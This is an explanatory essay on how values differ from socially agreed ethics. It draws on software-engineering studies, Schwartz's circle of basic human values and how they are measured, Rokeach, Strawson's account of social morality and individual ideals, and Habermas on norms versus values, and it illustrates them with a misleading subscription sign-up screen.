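# Values and Ethics: How Guiding Principles Differ from Socially Agreed Moral Expectations

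## What do "values" and "ethics" mean when they are contrasted?

Values are the things that a person, group or company treats as important and uses to choose actions and judge people and events. Ethics, when contrasted with values, means the moral expectations that a society agrees on. The two overlap, since most societies expect honesty and many people also value it. But people also value many things that nobody has a right to demand of them, and some members of a society may place no value on things it does demand. Psychologists, philosophers and software engineers have all made a similar distinction, though not always with the same boundary or terms.

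A developer at a company that sells a photo-editing app by subscription values novelty. She picks projects that let her work with unfamiliar tools, grows restless when a job turns into maintenance, and admires colleagues who try odd ideas. Few people would call her a better or worse person for this, and a colleague who values stability has done nothing wrong either. Then her manager asks her to design a sign-up screen that hides that the free trial becomes a paid plan after a week. Users can object to that screen whatever the developer cares about, and telling them that she places little value on candour would not answer their objection.

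Some developers do have priorities like hers. In *Measuring Human Values in Software Engineering*, Winter, Forshaw and Ferrario (2018) asked twelve software practitioners to arrange statements on a grid by how much each one mattered to them in a particular project, then looked for statistical patterns. Three fitted a pattern that put having fun at work at or near the top, and two fitted another that ranked taking risks and freedom of thought highly. The sample is too small to show how common such priorities are, but some practitioners are evidently guided by priorities with no obvious place in morality.

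### The contrast as software engineers state it

Whittle, Ferrario and colleagues (2019) conclude in *A Case for Human Values in Software Engineering* that values and ethics are different things. They use "ethics" to mean "societally-agreed moral expectations", whereas a value can be good or bad, and values as such carry "no moral connotation". The paper argues that software teams know how to handle business value and technical qualities such as security and performance, but have little guidance on the wider range of human values. It takes its list of these from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose surveys in 68 countries led him to ten values that all cultures recognise as legitimate. Schwartz does not rank the ten morally, so wealth counts as just as valid a value as social justice.

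That last phrase claims too much. A value that can be bad has some moral connotation, and almost anyone would call social justice a moral idea. The argument supports a more modest claim, that calling something a value means someone considers it important, whether or not they should. Two of the same authors, Jon Whittle and Waqar Hussain, later co-wrote *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (Shahin, Hussain and colleagues, 2021), which makes the more guarded claim that some values have moral import but not all values derive from ethics or moral philosophy. On this wording, honesty can be both a value and a moral expectation, while novelty is ordinarily just a value.

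Other software researchers have taken up the contrast. In *Sustainability Competencies and Skills in Software Engineering*, Heldal, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) interviewed practitioners from 28 organisations in nine countries and recommended training topics, including "values and ethics". They describe ethics as "culturally agreed-upon moral principles" and add that "values make no moral judgment". The second phrase is quoted from a magazine column that Whittle wrote alone in 2019, so it is evidence that the distinction has spread, not that a separate group arrived at it. Heldal and his colleagues also soon depart from this neutral view of values. In the same passage, they want software to respect the "core values" of social justice, transparency and diversity, and they urge professionals to follow a code of ethics. Sorathiya and Ginde (2024), in *Ethical software requirements from user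 reviews*, likewise accept that values and ethics may differ, but stress how closely human values and ethical values are connected.

The same act can violate both a company's values and wider ethical standards. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that made them look cleaner in emissions tests than they were on the road. Whittle et al. present this as a breach of the company's own stated value of "responsible thinking", and report that the chief executive then resigned, the share price fell 30%, and sales dropped 25% within a year. Sorathiya and Ginde cite the same episode as an ethical failure. Both descriptions are right, but for different reasons. If Volkswagen had professed no value except growth, it could not have been accused of betraying "responsible thinking", but it could still have been accused of deceiving regulators and buyers.

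The distinction also widens what a software team has to think about. The software engineer Grady Booch told a conference in 2015 that every line of code has "a moral and ethical implication". Whittle and colleagues prefer to say that every line has "a values implication". They add that the sentiment is the same, but the meaning differs slightly because a decision can involve values without raising a moral question. For example, whether an app opens on a blank canvas or a set of templates is a choice between creativity and ease, and in most circumstances neither option wrongs anyone.

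### Value, preference, norm, law and code

Several nearby terms are easy to confuse with values or with ethics, and the subscription app can illustrate all of them.

A **value** holds across situations and has a rank among a person's other values. Schwartz, as Shahin and colleagues quote him, calls values goals that "serve as guiding principles in people's lives". The developer's love of novelty shows in her choice of jobs, books and holidays, and it outranks security when the two conflict. A person's value priority is how much one value matters to them relative to the others. Some software methods use "value" to mean economic worth, so a feature that "delivers value" may not serve any human value.

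A **preference** is a liking for one option over another, and it may apply only to the choice at hand. The developer prefers a new graphics library to the old one for this screen, perhaps because she loves novelty or just likes the look of the documentation. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn, whose definition Sorathiya and Ginde reproduce, tied values to a conception of "the desirable", which is more than what a person happens to desire. For example, someone can want a cigarette without valuing smoking.

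A **moral norm** is a rule about what people must or must not do, and others may demand that they follow it. One example is "Do not deceive users about what they will pay." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, psychologists distinguish acts that people judge wrong only because a convention or an authority forbids them from acts that people judge wrong regardless, treat as serious, and object to for reasons of harm, rights or justice. Concealing a charge from users belongs in the second group, since they would lose money they never agreed to spend even if every rival firm did the same.

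A **social norm** is a rule that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to. On the developer's team, everyone posts a picture of a new screen in the group chat before release. The team next door holds a Friday meeting instead, and neither habit wrongs anyone. However, Barrett (2026) points out in *Morality* that conventions can vary between communities in seemingly arbitrary ways, yet people often moralise them, so that breaking a custom starts to seem morally wrong.

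According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, **law** differs from morality in having explicit written rules, penalties, and officials who interpret the rules and apply the penalties. A consumer statute might require the app to show the price before the trial begins and let a regulator fine the company. In a country without such a statute, the misleading screen would be lawful, but users would still have a moral complaint. People often judge and change laws for moral reasons, which would make little sense if legality determined what is moral.

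A **code of conduct** is a written set of standards for the members of a profession or an organisation. The app company's code might require designers to print renewal terms in the same type size as the offer. That rule would bind only the company's own designers. A rule in a code may restate a moral norm, add detail to one, or cover a non-moral matter such as who approves travel expenses.

A morally neutral value can become subject to a moral norm in some circumstances. In *Ethics vs. Morality*, Comstock (2022) writes that drinking a bottle of water is neither moral nor immoral, but if three people are stranded at sea with one bottle, it is unacceptable for one of them to drink it all. Similarly, suppose the developer who values novelty replaces a well-tested payment component with an untried one because the new one is more interesting, and customers' card numbers leak. Her critics could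 object that she let her taste for new things outweigh the safety of people who had trusted the app, without objecting to the taste itself.

### Three senses of "ethics"

The word "ethics" causes more confusion than "values" because it has at least three meanings, which Michael Davis separates in *Engineering and ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998). It can mean ordinary morality, the philosophical attempt to understand morality as a rational undertaking, or special standards that govern the members of a group because they are members.

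All three could come up in one conversation about the sign-up screen. A user who calls the screen unethical appeals to ordinary morality. A philosopher who asks why deception is wrong, and whether it is always wrong, is doing ethics as a study. A professional body that disciplines the designer applies its own standards, which Davis likens to law because they have a jurisdiction. An engineer cannot escape them by saying she never promised to follow the code. According to Davis, the profession replies that she committed herself when she claimed to be an engineer.

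Ordinary moral expectations about honest work are older than engineering codes, which are also fairly recent, and older than the philosophical study of engineering ethics. Davis dates formal codes to no earlier than the mid-1800s in England, 1900 in the United States and the 1950s in Germany, and the philosophical study to the 1970s.

When ethics is contrasted with values, "ethics" has to mean something close to ordinary morality, specifically the moral expectations a society actually agrees on. Philosophical ethics does not fit, because philosophers regularly criticise what their societies agree on. A professional code does not fit either, because it can require more of engineers than society expects of everyone, and it may leave out much that society does expect.

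### Writers who draw the line elsewhere

Writers use these terms differently, sometimes in opposite ways. Comstock treats ethics as a code that a society or profession prescribes, and morality as the beliefs and conduct of individuals or groups. Barrett reports that some scholars draw a similar distinction, treating morality as the individual's sense of right and wrong and ethics as the standards of a community. He adds that others contest this distinction and that there may be no difference at all.

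Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas at Austin, uses the terms in nearly the opposite way. It defines morals as a society's accepted principles of right conduct, while "ethics" can refer to personal beliefs, as in "My ethics prevent me from cheating". The site notes that many people would also use "morals" in that sentence. It defines values as a society's shared beliefs about what is good or bad and how people should act. This is very close to what Whittle and his co-authors mean by ethics, so setting the site's "values" against their "ethics" would contrast two nearly identical ideas.

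Definitions vary even within the software literature. Winter and colleagues define values as the principles that influence decisions, ethics as moral guidance through codified principles, and morals as descriptions of the goodness or badness of actions. Maria Angela Ferrario co-wrote both that paper and the 2019 article that defines ethics by social agreement. Codified principles and agreed expectations often coincide, but a society can expect things that nobody has written down.

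Some philosophers separate "ethics" further from social rules. *What Does It Mean to Live a Good Life?* (Piippo, 2011) quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that moral standards concern "how we ought to treat others" and ethical standards how we ought to live ourselves. The host who introduced him at the Carnegie Council (2011) gave a similar summary and said Dworkin wanted to integrate the two because he thought each depended on the other. P. F. Strawson similarly used "ethical" for pictures of a good life and "moral" for rules that bind people in a society. According to the reference article *Ethics and Morality*, Bernard Williams treated ethics as the broad question of how one should live and morality as a narrower system within it, though common usage does not support him.

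For a reader from software engineering, Dworkin's vocabulary reverses the contrast. He would treat whether a life spent chasing novelty is a good one as an ethical question, and the misleading sign-up screen as a moral one. His "ethics" is therefore closer to what Whittle calls values, but the match is loose because Dworkin was asking how people *ought* to live, while a list of someone's values records only what that person treats as important.

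### What people value, what a society accepts, what is justified

Arguments about values and ethics mix three questions that require different kinds of evidence, so swapping one word for another will not clear up the confusion.

Researchers can study what particular people or groups value by asking them or by watching what they choose, as in the grid exercise with twelve practitioners. Being an honest and trustworthy colleague ranked lower in that study's risk-taking pattern than in the other patterns. This finding describes those practitioners' priorities, but it does not show that they behaved dishonestly or weaken their obligation to be honest.

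A society's accepted morality, which H. L. A. Hart called positive morality, consists of the moral norms its members endorse and hold each other to. These norms are also facts about people, but a ranking of personal priorities will not reveal them, since a developer may care little for candour and still agree that users are entitled to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a large and varied society may have no single code that all its members regard as most important, so the term "societally-agreed" can overstate how much people agree.

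Critical morality, the set of principles by which people judge an accepted morality, concerns what is justified, and that depends on reasons. Suppose a survey found that most people in a country saw nothing wrong with free trials that turn into paid plans without notice. The survey would show that people there accept the practice, but someone could still argue that it is wrong because users cannot consent to a charge they do not know about, and a second survey would not rebut that argument.

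The claim that wealth is as valid a value as social justice can be read in three ways. If it means that people value both, it is sound, because cultures everywhere recognise both. If it means that societies accept both equally, it is doubtful, because people blame one another for injustice far more readily than for indifference to money. If it means that both are equally justified, it needs an argument, which Schwartz's surveys cannot provide.

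## How do psychologists describe values without judging them?

Shalom Schwartz, whose ten values Whittle and colleagues borrowed, wanted to explain why people in every society recognise the same values, and why some values go together while others conflict. He did not set out to decide which values are good. His account is now the most widely used. It was the most common model of values in the literature that *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reviews, with 34 articles.

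### What counts as a value

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz adds to the definition of values as guiding principles that hold across situations and differ in importance. Values are beliefs tied to emotion, so a person who values independence will probably resent being told what to do. They are also more abstract than norms and attitudes, which usually concern a particular action or object.

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) add that values affect behaviour through trade-offs. If the developer from the photo-app company leaves for a start-up that may fold within a year, her decision reflects both her love of novelty and how little she cares about security.

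None of these features involves morality, so both a craving for power and a commitment to justice can have all of them. People also don't always act on their values. According to *Values psychological perspectives* (2015), values predict behaviour when something brings them to mind, but circumstances can still prevent people from acting on them.

### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz derives his values from three problems that every human group has to solve: meeting individuals' biological needs, coordinating with one another, and surviving as a group. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, because conversations and communities don't last long if people never restrain impulses that hurt others. Since the problems are universal, he expects people everywhere to recognise the values that address them.

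| Value | Goal | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently; creating and exploring | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
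| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that may harm others or break social expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

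The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, so the last value, universalism, is next to the first, self-direction. Tradition and conformity share one wedge. Two axes cross the circle. One runs between openness to change (independence and new experience) and conservation (order and self-restraint). The other runs between self-enhancement (one's own success and dominance) and self-transcendence (the interests of others).

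Neighbouring values are compatible because a single action can serve both. A developer who works every weekend on a demonstration for investors may win recognition for her skill and a more senior post, which serves both achievement and power. Opposing values conflict because acting on one tends to block the other. The developer cannot spend those same weekends helping a colleague who has fallen behind, so her pursuit of achievement gets in the way of benevolence. Most people care about both values, and they can do so without logical contradiction. The conflict arises when they have to act, and Schwartz (2022) reports that people everywhere experience it.

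The circle also allows predictions that a plain list would not. If one value has the most positive correlation with an attitude and another has the most negative, the correlations for the remaining values should fall between them in their order around the circle. Schwartz illustrates this with data from more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2002–3, who said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who prioritized tradition and conformity tended to disagree, as he had expected, while those who prioritized universalism or hedonism tended to agree.

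The borders between the ten values are drawn for convenience. Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel, on which red shades into orange with no line between them, and in 1992 he called his own way of dividing it "arbitrary". *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the circle into 19 values. It splits six of the original ten, so that security, for instance, becomes personal security and societal security. It also adds humility and "face" (protecting one's public image), which had lain on the borders.

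The finer divisions between values can matter for predicting opinions. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, people who cared about the stability of society were more likely to think that immigration had bad consequences, but concern for personal safety did not predict that opinion. When Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries, the results supported the distinctions and most of the predicted order.

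### How researchers measure values

Schwartz's first questionnaire lists 57 value terms, such as "equality" and "wealth", each with a short explanation. Respondents rate each one as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). This abstract task worked less well for teenagers and people with little schooling, so he wrote a second kind of questionnaire that never uses the word "values". Respondents read short portraits of people, such as "It is important to her to have a good time", and rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). In both questionnaires, respondents rate wealth and equality on the same scale without having to say whether either is a good thing to want.

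A raw rating does not reveal a person's priorities, because some people give high numbers to nearly everything. Researchers therefore subtract each person's average rating from that person's rating of each value, a step they call centring:

centred score = rating of the value − that person's average rating of all the values

Suppose the developer and her manager fill in the portrait questionnaire and both give achievement a 5. The developer's average across all values is 4.0, and her manager's is 5.2.

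| | Rating of achievement | Average rating | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| Manager | 5 | 5.2 | −0.2 |

The developer and the manager gave the same answer, but achievement is a high priority for the developer and a fairly low one for the manager. If a chance of professional recognition conflicted with something else each of them valued, the developer would be more likely to choose the recognition.

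*Rethinking vegetarianism* describes centring as an established practice, used to remove response bias. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) also justifies centring on the grounds that what people do usually depends on the relative priority of the values that favour an action and those that oppose it.

Centring discards information about absolute importance. The manager's −0.2 does not mean that she is indifferent to achievement, because a 5 on this questionnaire means "like me". The centred score also cannot show whether she cares deeply about almost everything or just ticks high numbers out of habit.

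### What most societies rank highest and lowest

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared value rankings across 63 nations, using three sets of samples. The most important set came from 13 nations, and its samples were representative or nearly representative of a country, a region or a large group within one. The other two consisted of about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 college students in 54.

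Benevolence came first in all three sets and power came last. Self-direction and universalism followed closely behind benevolence, while tradition and stimulation ranked near the bottom. Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism fell in between. Agreement among nations was strong. In 83% of the samples, the importance ratings of the ten values correlated at 0.80 or more with the international average, where 1 is a perfect match.

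Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the order reflects what societies need from their members. Groups depend first on cooperation among people who live and work closely together, which benevolence supports. They also need people who will work hard and solve problems, which self-direction encourages. Power ranks low because people who pursue it often harm or exploit others, though societies have to tolerate some ambition so that people will take on demanding work. Schwartz and Bardi present this explanation as plausible but say that there is no definitive evidence for it.

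The main exception was Africa, where the average person in the samples of black teachers and students put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. For the African samples, Schwartz and Bardi point to large households, averaging more than ten people, in which life depends on obeying shared rules and children have little privacy. Poor data may explain part of the difference, because in six samples from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers did not clearly separate several of the values.

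Because so many societies share this order, a group's top value may reveal little about the group. American students put benevolence first, but so did most other samples, so this ranking is weak evidence that they are unusually caring. Schwartz and Bardi thought it was more informative that the Americans rated universalism 1.7 standard deviations below the international norm and achievement 1.7 above it.

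### How far the model holds across countries

Published counts of the countries where the theory has been tested differ, mainly because researchers kept adding data. Schwartz first tested it in 20 cultural groups in 1992. He and Bardi used 63 nations in 2001, *Basic Human Values* gives 67, and the 2012 revision drew on 344 earlier samples from 83 countries. Whittle and colleagues (2019) give 68, which was already out of date, while *Advancing the Study of Human Values in Software Engineering* (Winter, Forshaw and colleagues, 2019) gives 82, which is much closer to the total by then. These differences do not affect the theory. Who took part matters more, because most of the samples behind the 2001 comparison consisted of teachers or students, who have more education than the general public.

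Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the 19 values on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using data from 2017 to 2020. They mapped the answers, placing two values close together if people who rated one highly also tended to rate the other highly. When they pooled all the groups, the 19 values appeared in exactly the predicted order. Individually, 40 of the 49 groups matched the overall map well on both dimensions, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly differed from it on one. Some values were hard to measure. For example, the three questions on humility produced acceptably consistent answers in only four groups.

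The same study limits the conclusions researchers can draw about differences between nations. People across the groups seemed to understand the questions in much the same way, with some doubt about achievement and power, but people in different countries did not appear to use the scale from the same starting point. A researcher can therefore report that Poles rank benevolence above power, but should be wary of claiming that Poles value benevolence more than Swedes do. The American comparison with an international norm deserves the same caution, although it came from the older questionnaire.

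*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the model with 9,590 questionnaires collected in China between June 2023 and May 2024. The results supported both axes of the circle, but some values appeared in unexpected places. Being a reliable member of one's group, which Schwartz counts as part of benevolence, lay between self-enhancement and conservation. Wang and colleagues suggest that in China a reputation for keeping one's word is both a social duty and a condition of success. If so, the same portrait can express concern for others in one country and concern for one's standing in another.

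The Chinese participants also departed from the usual ranking by putting the safety and stability of society first and caring for people close to them second. As in the usual ranking, the two forms of power came last. The participants' average age was only about 21, and the circle fitted poorly among the 91 people in their fifties, so the results describe Chinese teenagers and young adults better than the country as a whole.

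### Where earlier definitions bring judgement back in

In his definition, Schwartz calls values "desirable" goals, using a word that was central to the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn's 1951 definition. Kluckhohn used it to mean what a person thinks it is right or fitting to want. A tired programmer may badly want to leave a bug for the next shift, but if she believes that good engineers fix their own mistakes, that belief is still one of her values.

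On this definition, every value involves a judgement, but the judgement belongs to the person who holds the value. A psychologist can report that the programmer thinks she ought to fix the bug without taking a view on whether she ought to. The judgement need not be moral. Kluckhohn thought people could justify their values on moral, rational or aesthetic grounds. A designer who considers an uncluttered screen worth striving for therefore holds a value in his sense, even if she would never call a cluttered one morally wrong.

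The psychologist Milton Rokeach distinguished moral values from non-moral ones. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* explains that he asked people to rank 18 "terminal" values, which are states worth reaching, and separately 18 "instrumental" values, which are ways of behaving that help people reach them. In *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), Rokeach divided the instrumental values into two kinds. Moral values, such as being honest or responsible, concern how people treat one another, and people feel guilty when they violate them. Competence values, such as being logical or imaginative, concern personal ability, and people feel ashamed or inadequate when they fall short of them.

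Rokeach's distinction between moral and competence values fits many cases. A developer who lies to a client about a deadline has something to feel guilty about, while one who writes a clumsy algorithm may only be embarrassed. But the distinction is less clear when other people depend on someone's competence. An engineer whose careless reasoning leaves patients' records exposed may well feel guilty, and the patients would think she should. The distinction also covers only ways of behaving, so it does not classify equality, which Rokeach listed as a terminal value. He did, however, separate personal goals from social ones among the terminal values.

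Schwartz began with Rokeach's survey but dropped the moral label. The division between moral and other values is still visible in his groupings. He put honesty and responsibility under benevolence, being capable under achievement, and creativity under self-direction.

### Does a neutral model make the values neutral?

Schwartz's model measures wealth and social justice in the same way and places them on a circle according to how people's ratings go together. Whittle and colleagues base their distinction between values and ethics on this neutrality, but a neutral way of describing values does not show that the values themselves have no moral connotation. A criminologist can record how often burglary and jaywalking occur in one table without condemning either, but that does not make burglary morally neutral.

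A person can also recognise a value without approving of it. Someone filling in the first questionnaire can understand what it would be to live for wealth and still mark it −1, meaning that it is opposed to her principles.

Some of Schwartz's definitions have moral content. In the version with 19 values, one part of universalism is a commitment to equality, justice and protection for all people. It would be hard to explain what someone with that commitment wants without using moral terms, since caring about justice involves thinking that people have a claim to fair treatment. By contrast, an observer can fully describe stimulation, a taste for novelty and challenge, without mentioning what anyone owes to anyone else.

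The international ranking puts benevolence at the top and power at the bottom, but it does not establish which values are moral. Self-direction ranks almost as high as benevolence, yet few people would blame a colleague for being content to follow instructions. According to Schwartz and Bardi, a value can rank high because it helps a group solve problems. That does not make it something people may demand of one another. To find out which values people regard as moral, researchers have to ask them, as Schwartz did in a separate study.

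Winter and colleagues offer a better argument for separating values from ethics, because they start with examples of what motivates people to act. They cite a letter in which Google employees urged their chief executive to withdraw from Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The employees appealed to the company's moral responsibility, but they also warned of damage to its brand and its ability to attract talent. A company can value a strong brand and act on that value, though people do not ordinarily consider it a moral matter. One such example is enough to show that not all values are moral, even if some, such as justice, are.

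## How do philosophers separate ideals of life from moral demands?

A company owes its customers an honest price but doesn't owe anyone a strong brand, even if its managers care about both equally. The strength of their feeling therefore cannot explain the difference. In *Social Morality and Individual Ideal*, Strawson (1961) looks for an explanation by separating the lives people admire from the demands they may make of one another.

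### Many pictures of a good life

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson starts from the fact that people imagine ideal ways to live. Some admire self-sacrifice or personal honour, while others dream of power, luxury, solitude or closeness to nature. Any of these can form the core of a personal ideal, a way of life that a person finds good and compelling without demanding it of everyone.

These pictures conflict, and one person can find several of them compelling at different times, even within a day. A programmer might finish a biography of a monk and resolve to own less, then spend the evening planning a start-up. Strawson says that few people have one larger ideal in which all these pictures have a place. He grants that people's conduct varies much less than their imagination, but he thinks the imagination matters because it lets them sympathise with lives they will never lead. Someone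 can hold steadily to her own ideal and still want other people to live by ideals incompatible with it.

Strawson calls the area of ideals of life the region of the ethical and says that it contains "truths but no truth". His example is the failed attempt at friendship between the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the novelist D. H. Lawrence. An observer who knows both men's outlooks can say that Russell is right and speaks for civilisation, and also that Lawrence is right and speaks for life. Strawson does not expect anyone to reconcile the two outlooks, and he prefers that both exist.

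An ideal in this sense is broader than any one of Schwartz's ten values. The ideal of ascetic retreat, for example, includes a ranking of many values, with pleasure and power near the bottom. It may also have little effect on how its admirers act, so a questionnaire about guiding principles could miss it.

### Rules that a society cannot do without

Nearly every ideal depends on other people. Nobody can be a magnanimous host or a great scholar without some form of social organisation, and no organisation lasts unless its members regularly meet certain expectations. Strawson provisionally identifies morality with the observance of rules of the kind a society needs to exist. On this minimal account, morality is "a kind of public convenience", important only because everything that matters depends on it.

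The basic element of the account is a demand that a society makes on someone because the person belongs to it, holds a position in it, or stands in some relation to another member. The society backs this demand with its approval and power. A "society" can be a nation, a family or a profession, and even a close friendship can have its own internal morality. For example, if the developers on a team depend on one another to review code by an agreed day, each is subject to the demand to do so as a member of the team, even one who places little value on diligence.

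Strawson thinks the minimal account is useful because it makes sense of familiar ideas that philosophers had neglected, such as medical ethics or the honour code of a military caste. It also makes duty less mysterious. Calling someone conscientious usually means that others can rely on her to do what her position requires. He quotes a professor who said, "For me to be moral is to behave like a professor."

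But Strawson does not think the account is adequate. Many people believe that being moral matters in itself, and he sees a lot in that objection. Others object that a moral rule must apply to all human beings, whereas societies have very different rules and often demand different things of different classes. A philosopher could make any rule universal by rewording it, so that a rule for Samoan witch-doctors applied to everyone if they were Samoan witch-doctors. Strawson finds this futile. He is only a little more impressed by the proposal of a single universal rule that people should perform the duties of their station, whatever those are.

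### When a backed demand becomes a moral one

Strawson tries to repair the account by asking what interest an individual has in morality. One answer is that people need a society in which to pursue their ideals, but this suits those with comfortable lives and restless imaginations, and societies make demands on everyone. A broader answer is that nobody can pursue any aim outside a society, so everyone has an interest in having some system of rules. But a prisoner in a labour camp also needs some social order, and that need gives him no interest in the camp's rules.

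The difficulty comes from the idea that a society backs its rules. The group that approves and enforces the rules may be only the dominant part of the society, although people tend to picture the whole society enforcing them on itself. The rules still bind everybody. Suppose a man has no place in the dominant group and the rules protect none of his interests. He is obliged to obey in the sense that others will punish him if he does not, but Strawson says he is hardly *morally* obliged.

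De Mesel and Cuypers (2024), in *Strawson's Account of Morality and Its Implications for Central Themes*, identify two conditions that he adds to the minimal account:

- A demand on a person is moral only if it belongs to a system that also makes demands on others in that person's interest.
- The people subject to the system must generally recognise that they have some obligations under it.

Strawson tests these ideas on masters and slaves. If the rules only require slaves to obey, the slaves have no stake in them. The slaves gain some interest in the actual rules they live under when those rules also make demands on the masters, such as to feed their slaves and not maim them. If the masters accept these demands as obligations, and not just as sensible management, it begins to make sense to say that a slave might recognise moral obligations too. Strawson claims only that this brings the system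 "at least one step nearer" to a moral relationship.

Strawson's caution is necessary, because a rule against maiming slaves does not justify slavery. The two conditions help show whether a system of demands is a morality, but an unjust system could meet them. He also does not say how much protection is enough. Someone who thinks slaves owe their masters nothing can therefore accept his account of what a morality is and still condemn the morality of a slave society.

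Having an interest in the rules is also different from acknowledging them. A man could see that the system protects him and decide to exploit it, following its rules only when that benefited him. Strawson finds no contradiction in this, but it would require constant hypocrisy, and he thinks such thorough egoism is rare. If most people lived that way, there would be no moral demands left for the egoist to exploit.

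This account raises a problem for the phrase "societally-agreed moral expectations", which Whittle and colleagues used to define ethics. An expectation can look agreed because the people with power agree on it. Critics have accused Strawson of ignoring power in his better-known essay on moral responsibility, "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). De Mesel and Cuypers reply that Strawson explicitly connects moral demands with power in the 1961 paper, and that this connection makes it possible to criticise how people hold one another responsible.

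They also distinguish two kinds of anger. On their reading, a person who feels resentment may be reacting only on behalf of her own interests and ideals, while a person who feels indignation reacts as a member of a group and expects the other members to share the demand behind it. The developer who loves novelty may resent her manager for giving her another maintenance job. If he took credit for her work, she could be indignant and would expect her colleagues to be too, including those who enjoy maintenance.

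### Criticising a morality from within

Strawson thinks that every morality requires some reciprocity, since nobody may insist on a claim against others while refusing to recognise any claim in return. The particular rules can vary, and what Spartans demand of each other may have no counterpart elsewhere. But some interests are so basic that people would hardly acknowledge a system that failed to protect them, so almost any morality will include some duty to help others, not to injure them, and to be honest. Users who object to a sign-up screen that hides a charge are relying on one of these shared demands, and they need not share any ideal of life with the company to do so.

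Strawson argues that people can call their society's moral demands wrong even if morality consists of the demands a society makes. He says critics usually do this by extending general ideas that the morality already contains, such as justice, integrity and humanity. For example, a master who accepts that he must not starve his slave has admitted that the slave's interests can give rise to claims, so a critic can ask why those claims stop at food. In the same way, people can come to recognise obligations to strangers outside their society.

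Some moralists say that true morality appears only when moral demands have been extended to everyone. Strawson thinks their zeal has overcome their sense of reality. His own account explains how criticism can start inside a society, but not which extensions of the existing ideas are correct, so the critic still has to argue for each one.

### Where ideals and demands meet

Ideals and moral demands can conflict even when no one is being selfish. A developer whose ideal is a life of invention may owe her users another year of dull security fixes. For some people the two coincide, because their ideal is to do their duty faithfully throughout their lives. An ideal can also strengthen some demands and not others, as when someone tries to live by the command to love one another. A group can also build an ideal into the demands it makes on its members, as a military caste does with honour.

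Strawson expects personal ideals and common demands to be furthest apart in societies where people belong to many overlapping groups and can move freely between them. These people have to share some rules, but they need not share an idea of the good life. He thinks that anyone who sympathises with many ideals will feel most at home in such a liberal society, and will be the enemy, "though perhaps the sympathetic, enemy", of those who want to make their own ideal everyone's moral duty. On this view, a start-up may hope to attract people who live for its product, but an employee who does her job well and goes home at five has not wronged anyone.

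### Habermas on norms and values

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist, distinguished norms from values more sharply. In *Reconciliation through the Public Use of Reason*, he criticises the American philosopher John Rawls for treating rights as if they were goods for a society to distribute. Habermas objects that people cannot possess rights as they possess things. In his view, they enjoy rights only by exercising them, and have equal rights only if they recognise one another as free and equal. He thinks Rawls's mistake blurs four differences between norms and values.

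| | Norms | Values |
|---|---|---|
| What they guide | Doing what one ought to do, by following a rule | Pursuing what one finds most desirable |
| How people judge them | Valid or invalid | More or less attractive |
| How they bind | Absolutely, and equally for everyone they address | Relative to the culture or group that has adopted them |
| How they fit together | Norms for the same people must not contradict one another | Values compete for priority, and their order shifts |

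"Do not deceive users about what they will pay" is a norm in this sense. A designer can accept or reject it, but it would be odd for her to call it slightly valid, whereas she can value novelty slightly. Her studio could prioritize novelty this year and reliability next year without contradicting itself, but it would contradict itself if it required designers both to disclose the renewal price and to hide it.

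Habermas uses "norm" more narrowly than people usually do, so a team's habit of meeting on Fridays would not count. He also uses "ethics" in a different sense from software engineers when they contrast it with values. He calls a question ethical when it concerns what is good for a particular person or group, and moral when it concerns what is equally good for all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he holds that an ethical value can never outweigh a valid moral norm. The philosophers Charles Taylor and Martin Seel disagree, and argue in different ways that the good takes priority over the morally right.

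### What everyone affected could accept

To decide which norms are valid, Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, proposes what he calls the discourse principle, or (D): a norm can be valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in a practical discourse. A discourse is a discussion in which people try to settle a disputed claim by giving reasons. It has four main requirements:

- Nobody who could make a relevant contribution is shut out.
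- Everyone has an equal chance to contribute.
- The participants mean what they say.
- Nobody is under pressure, so only the better reasons can decide the matter.

Habermas requires acceptance to rest on reasons that convince everyone, so a mere bargain does not count. Users who put up with hidden charges because every rival app is worse have not accepted the charges in this sense. A popular vote would not be enough either if the voters were frightened or badly informed. The norms Habermas considers valid can therefore differ from a society's accepted morality.

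Habermas also proposes a principle of universalisation, or (U), for testing norms. The participants must imagine that everyone follows a norm and consider the foreseeable consequences and side effects for each person's interests and values. The norm is valid if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept those consequences.

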